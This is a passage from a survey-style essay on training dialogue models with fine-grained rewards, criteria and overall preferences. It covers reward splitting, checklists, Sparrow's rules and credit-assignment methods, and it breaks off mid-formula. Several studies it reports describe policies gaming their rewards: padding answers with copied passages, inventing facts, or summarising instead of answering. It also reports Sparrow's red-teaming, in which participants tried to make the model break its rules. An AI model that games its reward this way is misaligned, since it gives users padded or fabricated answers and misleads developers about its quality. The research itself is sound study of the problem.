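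Removing a reward altogether did more damage. Without the relevance reward, average length rose from 102 to 179 as the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. It did so because a copied sentence almost certainly counts as accurate, which earns 0.5, and may also raise the completeness score. The relevance reward cancels this gain by subtracting 0.6 for an off-topic sentence with two sub-sentences. Without the factual reward, the policy answered briefly without using the passages and invented much of what it wrote, and the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 82.5% to 64.0%.

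Each reward limited a fault that the others encouraged. If a developer omits the reward for an attribute, training on the remaining rewards may therefore make that attribute worse. Overall preference judgments offer some protection, since labelers can reject a bloated answer even if nobody has listed bloat as an error.

### Corrections in place of marks

An annotator can also show what is wrong with a reply by fixing it. If they delete an invented statistic and change nothing else, the difference between the two versions shows where the fault was. The two versions also make a cleaner comparison than two unrelated replies, each of which may be better in some ways and worse in others.

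Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, built a training set from such edits. They proposed the method for human annotators but used the language model Claude 2 to make small improvements to the less preferred replies in an existing dataset. Their reward model scores every token and averages the scores. If the two versions are equally long and the shared words score the same in both, the comparison depends only on what Claude changed.

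They then trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with PPO, and a judge model compared its replies with those of a fixed OpenAI model. The policy won 46.5% of comparisons after standard preference training, 51.2% when the reward model was trained on edited pairs but still gave one score per reply, and 51.6% when it also gave each token its own reward. Nearly all of the improvement came from the edited pairs, and the last 0.4 points are well within the margin of error of 1.8. Token rewards did cut PPO training time from four hours to two. Claude was also the judge, so part of the improvement may reflect a model's bias toward writing that resembles its own.

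Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Imitation* that edits are less precise than they look. Their method, FIGA, used ChatGPT to revise weak replies from the model Alpaca-7B, with a better reply as a guide. A standard algorithm then found the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turned each original into its revision. Training made the new words more likely, with a weight of 1, and the removed words less likely, with a weight of 0.5, and ignored unchanged words.

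FIGA averaged 34.9 across seven tests, compared with 31.7 for the starting model, 32.7 for DPO and 33.1 for PPO. That average mixes reward-model scores with tests of knowledge and social bias, so the size of the lead is hard to interpret. The comparisons between versions of FIGA are more informative. When training penalised every removed word, the average fell to 28.1, below the starting model. The version that scored 34.9 penalised a removed word only if the policy had given it a probability above about 55%. Training without any penalties lowered the average by only 0.7 points. Many words are probably removed only because the sentence around them changed, so the edits mark more than the errors.

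In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a combination of human marks and machine edits. The model answered demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Four annotators read pairs of replies, chose the better one, and highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticking reasons such as "It's too wordy". On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per reply.

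The model then rewrote its reply one disliked passage at a time, and the team trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Human judges compared the results on 40 new questions, and the team converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training data | Human Elo |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 |
| Human choices between two replies | 1465 |
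| Original reply against its first edit | 1525 |
| Original reply against the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and ordinary preferences implies that people would choose the newer policy's reply about 73% of the time. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 263 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. It is still better evidence of human approval than Wu and colleagues' result of 30.5% against 24.5%, and it comes from a more capable model.

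It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the marks. They contributed by guiding the rewriting, since training compared whole versions of a reply and never rewarded individual passages. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test rewriting without human marks, or with marks the model made itself, so some of the improvement could come from giving the model a second attempt. Training on each step rather than on the full rewrite added 22 points, which is within the margin of error.

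### Sentence labels on chat models

Other teams have kept labels attached to individual sentences during training, though models did the labelling. The cleanest comparison is in *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). DPO compares how probable each reply is under the trained model and the starting model, summing over the reply's sentences. If the long reply about the presentation is preferred, training therefore makes its false statistic more probable along with its advice. Mask-DPO omits false sentences in the preferred reply and true sentences in the rejected one from this sum, so training neither encourages the false statistic nor discourages accurate sentences in the rejected reply.

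Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without this mask, keeping everything else the same. The automatic fact-checker that had labelled the training sentences rated 77.5% of sentences correct with the mask and 68.4% without it. FactScore, a measure not used in the labelling, gave 25.6% with the mask and 23.4% without it. The FactScore gain is much smaller but safer to rely on, because the model may have learned to make errors that the first checker misses.

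In a further test on writing biographies, the trained model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average number of errors fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the average number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so part of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Wu and colleagues' completeness reward is meant to counter this, and Mask-DPO has no equivalent.

In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to score every sentence on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They then multiplied each sentence's term in the DPO formula by a weighted average of its five scores. They also paired the best sentences of the preferred reply with the worst of the rejected one, so that training concentrated on the clearest contrasts.

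The improvements were small. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 31.7 with ordinary DPO, 31.8 with a helpfulness score for each sentence and 32.1 with all five attributes. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of ten, the scores were 7.20, 7.34 and 7.44. On the second turn, the part of these tests closest to dialogue, DPO lowered the score from 6.84 to 6.60, while 2D-DPO kept it at 6.84. Qwen2-7B, the other model Li and colleagues trained, showed a similar pattern. These differences are a few tenths of a point in a judge model's scores, and neither method trained on how a user responded to the first reply.

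In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a written critique of each reply and a list of the good and bad phrases it mentioned. Their reward model learned to produce both. During PPO training, each token in a good phrase received +1, each token in a bad phrase received −1, and the rest received 0. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.7 on AlpacaEval and 7.58 on MT-Bench with these rewards, compared with 32.4 and 7.43 with a single score per reply.

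The result depended on how GPT-4o made the marks. When it labelled phrases directly, without first reasoning about the reply and writing a critique, the AlpacaEval score dropped to 28.6, well below that of the policy trained on a single score. Detailed rewards can do worse than a coarse one if the labelling is careless. Even the better reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad in these open-ended replies, and GPT-4o agreed with just 46% of its own negative marks. The policy improved anyway, perhaps because scattered mistakes average out over thousands of replies.

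In all three studies, a model supplied the labels, and in the last two a model also judged the replies. The studies show that sentence labels can improve the training of a chat model, but only CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment begins to address whether human labels would add enough to justify their price.

### What marking costs

Marking text by hand adds little work when annotators would have to read it closely anyway. Wu and colleagues' workers took about six minutes per question, and earned about $1.65, whether they marked and corrected one answer or compared four, although comparing covered more text in that time. CH-Wang and colleagues measured the extra time more directly, on the same pairs of replies. Choosing the better reply took 419 seconds, and choosing it while also marking both replies took 455, or 9% longer.

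CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately on which reply was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers reasonably point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so one annotator's omission doesn't mean disagreement with another's mark. But this also makes an unmarked sentence hard to interpret, and a reward model that treats it as "no error" will learn that some faults are acceptable. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by telling annotators to mark every error, which requires more careful work.

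Annotation time rises faster when each attribute needs a separate judgement. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) timed people comparing pairs of generated images. An overall comparison took 53 seconds. Comparing the images on eight attributes, such as brightness and distortion, took 186 seconds in total, about three and a half times as long.

### Choosing the right attributes

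Collins and colleagues also tested whether attribute scores help a reward model predict what people like. They used about 5,000 generated images, each rated for satisfaction by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The other first predicted up to twelve attributes, covering image quality and how well the image matched the prompt, then combined them to predict the same rating.

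The direct model was more accurate with the same number of images, and its advantage grew when the cost of collecting each attribute was included. The difference mostly disappeared when the two models picked the best of several new images. People preferred the direct model's pick in 25.6% of cases and the attribute model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the other 49.5%. They were unsure even more often about some of the attributes, and in 98.6% of cases could not decide which image was funnier.

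To find out why the attributes had not helped, the team replaced the human ratings with labels generated by a short set of rules. These labelled an image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes now did better than one trained only on the good-or-bad labels. Adding the other attributes made little difference, while training on only the wrong attributes made the predictions much worse.

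Detail therefore helped when the developer knew what the judgement depended on, which is the hard part with real people. The experiment is limited because a model supplied the attribute scores, which may not match what people see in an image. The attribute model also added its scores together, so it could not represent a quality that matters only when another is present. But developers also risk misjudging what matters in text, because a list of error types is a theory of what makes a reply good, and annotators can mark only the errors on the list.

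CH-Wang and colleagues built their list from a pilot study in which three annotators highlighted passages in 100 replies and explained each choice in their own words. The team sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, and added a box for anything else. The reasons for liking one include flagging a caveat, admitting uncertainty and being "engaging—maybe even a little funny". A reward based on Wu and colleagues' three error types would not credit any of these. The list came from replies to questions about documents, and CH-Wang and colleagues expect that social dialogue, advice and therapy would each need a new one.

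## The case for combining overall preference with specific criteria

A list of error types leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, and labelers comparing whole replies can prefer one whose faults they didn't notice. Some developers therefore train on both specific criteria and overall preference. They write criteria for faults that people tend to miss or that the model must avoid, and rely on overall preference for everything else. This works only if each signal corrects the other's mistakes, which depends partly on how the developer combines the scores.

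### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind tried this combination with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search Google and quote what it found. *Building safer dialogue agents* (DeepMind, 2022) describes two kinds of human feedback. In one, participants saw several replies to the same message and picked the one they liked most. A preference reward model learned from these choices, as in standard RLHF. Because some replies came with web evidence and some didn't, the reward model could also learn when an answer needed evidence.

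For the other kind of feedback, the team wrote 23 rules, including rules against making threatening statements, giving harmful advice and pretending to be a person. They gave each participant one rule and asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it, then judge whether Sparrow had done so. The team trained a rule reward model to predict these judgements. Its input included the text of the rule, so a single model could check all 23.

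During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward for each reply was its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, with deductions for length and faulty formatting. The reward was fine-grained in the number of attributes it covered, but it didn't show which sentence broke a rule because both reward models scored whole turns.

Averaging over 23 rules can make the penalty for a serious fault small. If each rule score runs from 0 for a clear violation to 1 for none, a reply that clearly breaks one rule lowers the average by only 1/23, or about 0.04. Whether that penalty outweighs the reply's greater appeal depends on how the developer scales the rule scores against the preference score.

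Participants who tried to make the trained Sparrow model break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, and the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. Participants also preferred Sparrow's replies to those of the baseline models, and judged 78% of its answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by the evidence it quoted. Having people compare an answer with quoted evidence is a better check on accuracy than asking them to spot errors unaided, although an answer can match its source and still be wrong.

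The 8% figure comes from conversations in which people were trying to cause failures, so the rate in ordinary conversation was presumably lower. The original model was trained with neither reward, so the comparison can't show what the rules added to preference training. To address this, the team trained versions of the model on preference alone, on rules alone and on both, then scored them with its own reward models. Preference training raised the preference scores and rule training raised the compliance scores, but the two goals partly conflicted, and by the reward models' measure, training on both produced a compromise.

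The team also compared specific rules with a single general rule against harm. Asking about rules separately produced more targeted judgements and made the rule reward model more efficient to train. One likely reason is that a participant who can elicit any kind of harmful response may stop at an insult, whereas one assigned the rule on medical advice has to ask about medicine.

Sparrow could follow its rules and still show social biases across many replies. Suppose a chatbot writes a hundred short stories about nurses and makes every nurse a woman. No single story breaks a rule against stereotyping, but together they stereotype nurses as women. A reward based on one reply at a time can't capture this pattern, however many rules it includes, and a labeler comparing two stories can't see it either.

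### Criteria for each request

Sparrow's rules were the same for every conversation. More recent methods use a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each request. For the person panicking about a presentation, one criterion might be whether the reply suggests something they can do tonight. A checklist is a rubric made up of yes/no questions.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests this approach against ordinary preference reward models. The researchers took 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each request, a language model read several replies of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and weighted each item from 0 to 100. Policies trained with these checklists performed better than policies trained with checklists written from the request alone, perhaps because many failures are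 hard to foresee.

A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then scored two replies to each request on every item. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged 25 scores per item. When a program could check an item, such as whether the reply contained a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO, using the reply with the higher weighted average as the preferred one.

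Other copies of the same model were trained on pairs chosen by Skywork, a leading preference reward model, and on pairs chosen by the same judge when it gave one overall score without a checklist. FollowBench measures how often replies meet every constraint in a request. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use more general requests, and a judge model scores the replies.

| Source of the training pairs | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
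|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge, one overall score | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge, checklist | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title overstates its results. Checklists scored highest on FollowBench and two other tests of explicit constraints, while Skywork, an ordinary reward model, lowered the starting model's score on two of the three and raised it on the other. But Skywork scored higher than checklists on both general tests, which are the closest to open-ended conversation. Its lead on AlpacaEval was 8.6 points, though correcting for length reduces this to 4.4, so part of the lead came from longer replies.

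The last two rows give the cleaner evidence for specific criteria, because the judge and its instructions were nearly identical in both. Adding a checklist improved all three results. One of the study's examples suggests why. The judge gave full marks to both a correct Spanish translation of a short greeting and a jumble of several languages. When it had to score translation accuracy separately, it gave the jumble 0.

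Checklists and Skywork have different strengths, so training on both might keep the advantages of each, but the researchers did not try it. They did find that specific items were not enough, because in early experiments the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, about whether the reply addressed the request directly, left out unnecessary information and suited the context. This item is close to an overall judgement, and it covers a failure that the specific items had not ruled out.

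These results also come from judge models, and the training requests came from conversations of at most two turns. The results therefore estimate human approval of single replies and don't show whether checklists improve longer conversations. Scoring took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Later work still needs a judge and hasn't settled who writes its criteria. However, Reflection's Beam model, which uses one rubric for all requests and a single verdict per comparison, shows that a judge can use specific criteria without scoring each one separately.

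### Several rewards for speech

Spoken conversation offers a clear test of combined rewards because a reply can have the right words and still fail through poor sound, the wrong emotion or bad timing. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, studied a model that writes its reply as text before speaking it. They generated ten possible replies at each turn of recorded telephone conversations and built four sets of preference pairs:

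- 51,100 pairs for the content of the reply, scored by a judge model
- 32,000 for audio quality, scored by an automatic estimator
- 61,000 for intelligibility, measured by how accurately speech recognition recovered the words
- 21,600 for emotion, measured by similarity to the person who actually spoke at that point in the call

In the last three sets, both replies in a pair used the same words, so the comparison depended only on how they sounded. The emotion reward targets human-likeness. The other rewards are closer to measuring approval, though no human labelers judged the replies.

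The team trained a separate model on each set, then two more on combinations of the sets. In the table, the "matching reward" row shows a different model in each column.

| Training | Content, out of 10 | Audio quality | Word errors | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| Matching reward only | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Content, audio and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | not reported |
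| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Higher scores are better for content and audio quality, and lower ones are better for word errors and emotion rank. Training on a single reward improved the quality it targeted. Training on three rewards improved all three qualities and reduced word errors more than the intelligibility reward did alone, so the different pairs may have taught overlapping skills. Content improved only slightly, and the all-reward model beat the untrained one in 54.4% of comparisons when ties counted as half a win.

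After training on all four rewards, the emotion in the model's replies was less similar to the human speakers' than before training. Arora and colleagues suggest that the content judge favoured safe, generic replies, which left less room for emotional expression. The mix of data may also have contributed, because the team pooled the pairs without setting explicit weights and only 13% of them were emotion pairs. If developers don't set weights, each quality may end up weighted by how much data is available for it.

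In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) combined feedback on the content and timing of replies. They collected conversations between the public and Moshi, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. A judge model rated Moshi's replies on seven attributes, including accuracy, safety, interrupting the user and failing to answer. When a reply scored badly, the judge supplied a better one. If the only problem was an interruption, the better reply used the same words but started after the user had finished.

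This produced 154,301 preference pairs, each from a different context. In 57% of them only the timing was wrong, in 20% only the content was wrong, and in the rest both were. The team trained Moshi on different subsets, then tested how well it answered spoken questions and whether it refused unsafe requests while answering safe ones. The last column shows how many words Moshi spoke before reaching a fixed amount of padding, the filler tokens between words.

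| Training pairs | Questions correct | Safety | Words spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Content only | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Failures to answer only | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| All pairs | 39.8% | 77.8% | 81.2 |
| Smaller, rebalanced mix | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

Oddly, the pairs about failing to answer improved accuracy and safety far more than the pairs about content. There were more than twice as many of them, which may explain some of the difference. They also taught Moshi to answer questions where it had stayed silent, which it had to do to get them right. But rewarding Moshi for answering made it talk four times as long. Using fewer of those pairs partly fixed this and kept most of the improvement in accuracy and safety.

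People then talked to the original Moshi and to the version trained on the rebalanced mix, and annotators rated 99 conversations with each. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version scored higher for coherence, engagement and relevance. In longer ones it was still more engaging, but with trade-offs in coherence and relevance. The annotators rated transcripts, so they could judge the words better than the pauses and interruptions that most of the original pairs were about.

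Both studies show that training on several qualities can work better than training on one. Neither compares its result with a model trained on people's overall preferences, so they can't show that specific rewards are better than standard RLHF for speech. They do show that rewarding particular qualities can damage others, which is why a developer might want an overall signal too. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) reward Moshi separately for handling pauses, taking turns, giving short signals of attention and responding to interruptions. Their overall signal is a judge model's score for response quality, which they use to stop the content from getting worse.

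*Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to combine the two signals. Its reward model compares the policy's spoken reply with a reference reply, given the whole conversation so far. If the training example has a rubric, the reward model judges the replies against it, and otherwise it compares them overall. Developers can write criteria for requests with clear requirements and use overall preference for casual conversation, without combining both scores in one formula for every reply.

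### Adding scores and setting minimums

When each reply has several scores, the rule for combining them can decide which reply ranks highest. Consider three replies to the person with the presentation: the long reply with the false statistic, one that gives only the advice to rehearse, and "Oh no. What's it on?" Suppose a preference reward model and two separate graders each score all three replies from 0 to 1.

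| Reply | Overall preference | Accuracy | Warmth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with the false statistic | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Advice only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| "Oh no. What's it on?" | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

An equally weighted sum ranks the long reply first, because its warmth and general appeal outweigh the invention. If the developer rejects any reply that scores below 0.5 for accuracy and ranks the rest by overall preference, the advice-only reply wins. If a reply has to score at least 0.5 on both criteria, only the short question passes.

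Weighted sums are popular because every improvement raises the reward, which gives the policy a signal to improve from any starting point. They are also sensitive to the weights. Here, raising the weight on accuracy from 1 to 1.2 is enough to make the short question score highest.

A minimum score prevents a charming reply from earning a high reward despite a serious fault. But if the minimum for accuracy is 0.5, a reply that scores 0.49 fails and one that scores 0.51 passes, even though the two may be equally accurate, given how often reward models are wrong. Above the minimum, greater accuracy also earns no extra reward unless it raises the preference score.

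Requiring a reply to pass every criterion is the strictest method, and often the least informative during training. If the policy generates eight replies and each fails at least one criterion, all eight earn 0 and the rewards don't show which was closest to passing. The problem grows with the number of criteria. A policy that passes each of ten independent criteria 80% of the time passes all ten only 11% of the time.

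Developers often mix these methods. The checklist researchers define an acceptable reply as one that passes every item, but they train on weighted averages. With ten equally weighted items, a reply that scores 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth fails that definition, yet its average of 90 beats a reply that scores 85 on every item. Arora and colleagues used minimums to choose training examples for content. They counted a reply as good only if the judge scored it highly and it wasn't repetitive, and as bad if it clearly failed on either count. They left out the replies in between, whose labels would have been least reliable.

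### Who decides what matters?

Each of the three replies about the presentation won under at least one rule for combining the same scores. Critics object that combining rewards therefore moves the hard judgement from the labelers to the developer, who must decide whether warmth can excuse an invented statistic. A developer who writes the criteria, weights and minimum scores has more ways to get this wrong than one who asks people which reply is better.

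Criteria can also fail in cases their designers didn't consider. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Zuccarelli, an outside commentator, warns that a rule may be right in most cases but miss "rarer and perhaps sensitive situations". Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind expected Sparrow to need many more rules, with a few high-level ones and then detail about particular cases. More rules would cover more situations but also give the designers more decisions to make. DeepMind called its rules preliminary and said a better set would need input from experts, users and affected groups.

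Defenders of specific criteria reply that an overall preference doesn't show how labelers weighed each criterion, whereas a developer can see and change explicit weights. *Open Rubric System* (2026) takes this further by writing its general principles as editable text. A judge model compares two replies on each criterion, and a separate step combines the verdicts. The developer can change the principles or how the verdicts are combined without retraining the judge.

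Even when the criteria can be edited, the question of who should write them remains open. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) trains a small model on 2,000 WildChat questions, using rubrics that GPT-4o writes from the viewpoints of several roles. Using several roles may produce criteria that a single author would miss. But because GPT-4o writes all the rubrics, they may share its assumptions, and the people affected still have no say.

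A developer can also test criteria against human choices. *C2* (2026) starts from ordinary judgements of which reply is better and trains a reward model on examples with no rubric, a helpful rubric or a misleading one, so that the model can learn when to ignore bad criteria. The reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, chose the better reply in 78.5% of cases on average across four benchmarks. That matched a reward model using rubrics from a model four times larger. Human preferences can therefore help correct a poor list of criteria, so the designer doesn't have to get everything right at the start.

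This defence works only where people's choices are a good guide. Criteria are most useful for faults that labelers overlook, such as a confident false statement. If a developer keeps only the criteria and weights that best predict labelers' choices, accuracy may get too little weight because labelers miss these faults. The developer then has to set its weight using better-informed judgements, such as those of people who have seen the evidence, or decide explicitly how much approval to give up for accuracy.

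## How fine should the signal be?

After deciding what to reward, a developer has to decide where in the reply the reward should go. Standard RLHF puts a single score at the end, while reward splitting divides that score among sentences, phrases or tokens. Supporters of splitting argue that a policy learns faster when the reward is close to the words that earned it. Critics answer that labelers judged the whole reply, so scores for its parts are largely guesswork and make training less stable.

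### The noise in a single score

Suppose a reply has ten sentences, and each raises or lowers its score by 1 with equal probability. If the third sentence is good, it adds 1, but PPO credits its tokens with the score of the whole reply, including the other nine sentences, whose total has a standard deviation of 3. About a quarter of the time, the reply's score is negative and training makes the good sentence less likely. These errors average out, but it takes 36 replies to bring the error in the average credit down to 0.5, and 156 if each reply has 40 sentences.

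*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem with giving each reply a single score is variance rather than bias. If the score is the sum of the tokens' true rewards, training on it gives the same average update as training on those rewards directly, even though nobody knows them. Each token is wrongly credited with the rewards of earlier tokens too, but it can't change those rewards, so their effect on the update averages out to zero. With enough replies, a single score would teach the policy the same thing as token rewards, so the practical case for splitting the score is that training might need fewer replies.

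Splitting the reward by sentence removes only part of the noise. If each of the ten sentences had its own reward, PPO would credit the third with its own reward and those of the seven after it, but not those of the two before it. The last sentence would have no noise, the first would have as much as before, and the average variance of the noise would halve.

If PPO's estimate of expected reward correctly reflected the quality of the reply so far, it would cancel the noise from earlier sentences without any splitting. Splitting should therefore help most when the estimate is poor, as it usually is early in training.

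### Precision that nobody supplied

Dividing the score of the long reply about the presentation among its tokens turns a labeler's single choice into about 50 numbers, and the reward model alone determines how those numbers differ.

Tokens are also hard to judge individually. Many are fragments of words, such as "Brit" and "cod" in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*). Others depend on what comes next. The word "never" in "90% of audiences never notice nerves" is neither good nor bad until the sentence ends, but most reward models process text from left to right, so they score each token without the words that follow it.

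*RED* (2024) rewards each token by how much it changes the reward model's score, as Wu and colleagues do for each sentence with their toxicity score. Suppose a reply scores 1.2 and each score for unfinished text is off by about 0.1. If those errors are unrelated, the difference between two such scores is off by about 0.14. Splitting the 1.2 among four sentences gives an average reward of 0.3, about twice that error. Splitting it among 50 tokens gives an average of 0.024, about a sixth of the error.

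How much this matters depends on the algorithm. If PPO adds up all the rewards from a token onward, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the score just before the token. The intermediate scores don't cancel in methods that weight each token's update separately.

### Ways of dividing the score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) splits the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. A token with 5% of the attention gets 5% of the reward. This takes almost no extra computation, since the reward model computes the weights anyway. But as Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAR*, attention wasn't designed to measure how much each token contributes to the score. The weights also can't be negative, so a bad phrase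 in a good reply still gets a reward. In *SCAR*'s example, a film review, much of the reward went to the final full stop.

Cao and colleagues' own method uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The reward model scores the reply with different parts blanked out, and each part gets the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parts could be added. Suppose a piece of advice scores 0.7 alone, a statistic scores 0.3 alone, and the two together score 0.8. The advice adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so it gets 0.6, and the statistic gets 0.2. An exact calculation for 20 parts would need about a million scores, so they use an approximation. The shares add up to the original score, so the same policy still scores highest.

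Cao and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-7B on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preferences between replies. A judge model rated the policy trained with Shapley values better than one trained with standard RLHF in 56.3% of comparisons, and better than one trained with attention weights in 54.9%. On this dialogue data, dividing the score evenly among all tokens gave an average reward of 6.17, compared with 6.93 for a single final score and 7.31 for Shapley values. An even split did beat the single score on film reviews and, narrowly, on summaries, so spreading the reward out sometimes helps by itself.

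Another approach, used in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is to train a reward model to score sentences from the start. The method credits each sentence with the change in the model's score and adds up these changes using learned weights. Training fits this total to ordinary preferences between whole replies. If the weights were all equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave a standard reward model, so any advantage has to come from the learned weights.

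This model scored 80.7% on RewardBench, 2.7 points above an otherwise similar whole-reply model and 4.4 above a token-level one. Most of the gain over the whole-reply model came from reasoning problems, where it led by 7.1 points. The advantage for conversation is small. This model led by 2.7 points on chat, 0.9 on difficult chat and 0.2 on safety. A judge model preferred the policy trained on sentence rewards over the one trained on whole-reply rewards in 58.5% of comparisons, but in only 51.4% after a correction for length.

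### Phrases, sentences or tokens?

Yin and colleagues compared four sizes of text unit for assigning rewards. They started a new phrase wherever the next token was hard for the language model to predict, reasoning that words within a phrase should be easier to guess. Their "sentences" also ended at commas and colons, so many were clauses. They trained a separate reward model for each size on the same preferences between whole replies, then trained the small chat model Phi-3-mini with PPO. Judge models graded the results, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

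| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 27.05 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.56 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Phrase | 31.05 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 7.58 |

Results don't steadily improve or worsen as the reward unit gets smaller. Phrase-level rewards did best on all three tests, while sentence-level and token-level rewards each beat whole-reply rewards on two tests and lost on one. Phrase-level rewards also did best with two other starting models, but with those models token-level rewards beat whole-reply rewards on nearly every measure.

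How the rewards were scaled mattered more than the choice of unit. The typical reward for a phrase varies with its position in the reply, so the team adjusted for position before training. Without any adjustment, the phrase-level policy scored 19.64 on AlpacaEval, well below the whole-reply policy. Phrase rewards could therefore appear much better or much worse than a single score, depending on the adjustment.

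He and colleagues ask whether methods like these improve on PPO because they assign credit more finely or because they bring in extra information. Two experiments help answer this because each uses the same reward model throughout. When Yin and colleagues' phrase-level model gave only a total at the end, the policy scored 27.15 on AlpacaEval, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with sentence-level rewards beat the one trained with the same model's total in 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4% after correcting for length. Finer placement seems to have helped in both cases, though only slightly in the second.

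The reverse arrangement, using an ordinary whole-reply model to reward phrases, failed badly when Yin and colleagues tried it. The AlpacaEval score fell to 14.39 and the average reply shrank from 2,164 characters to 691. Qiu and colleagues also got worse results when they used a whole-reply model to score sentences, and they blame its errors on unfinished text. Wu and colleagues' toxicity scorer had worked on unfinished text, perhaps because an insult is toxic wherever the text stops. Helpfulness is much harder to judge from part of a reply.

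Token-level rewards performed far better in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues. They trained a reward model to rewrite the rejected reply in each pair as the preferred one. The method scores a new reply by comparing it with the reward model's version. Tokens get +1 until the two first differ. After that, each token that differs from the reward model's prediction gets −1 and the rest get 0.

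The team used these marks either as token-by-token rewards or summed into a single reward. On single-turn safety dialogues with a 2-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the token-rewarded policy to the starting model in 88% of cases, and the policy trained on the sum in 71%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81% and 64%. The token-rewarded policies also kept more of their usefulness, while the policies trained on the sum refused more often. On summaries of dialogues, token rewards did only three points better than the summed reward at both model sizes.

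Tokens are not inherently too small to reward. Zhou and colleagues' reward model learned from the wording of the preferred replies, whereas a standard reward model learns only to score those replies above the rejected ones. The token scores from Zhou and colleagues' model contain information about wording that dividing a single score among the tokens could not provide.

### Sentences first, then tokens

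In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting a noisy overall score too finely amplifies the reward model's errors. They consider sentences the natural unit because people judge replies by whole claims and instructions. Their sentence-to-token (S2T) method first divides the score among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each one.

It first creates up to three variants of each sentence by deleting a single word, puts each variant back into the reply, and records how much the reward model's score changes. It also records the change in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A regression on these changes produces an influence vector, which shows what kind of change in meaning affects the score and how strongly.

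The sentences then divide the score by a rule based on Nash bargaining, a method from game theory for sharing a fixed sum. If vᵢ is the influence vector of sentence i, the method solves

uᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ), with βᵢ = 1 / uᵢ

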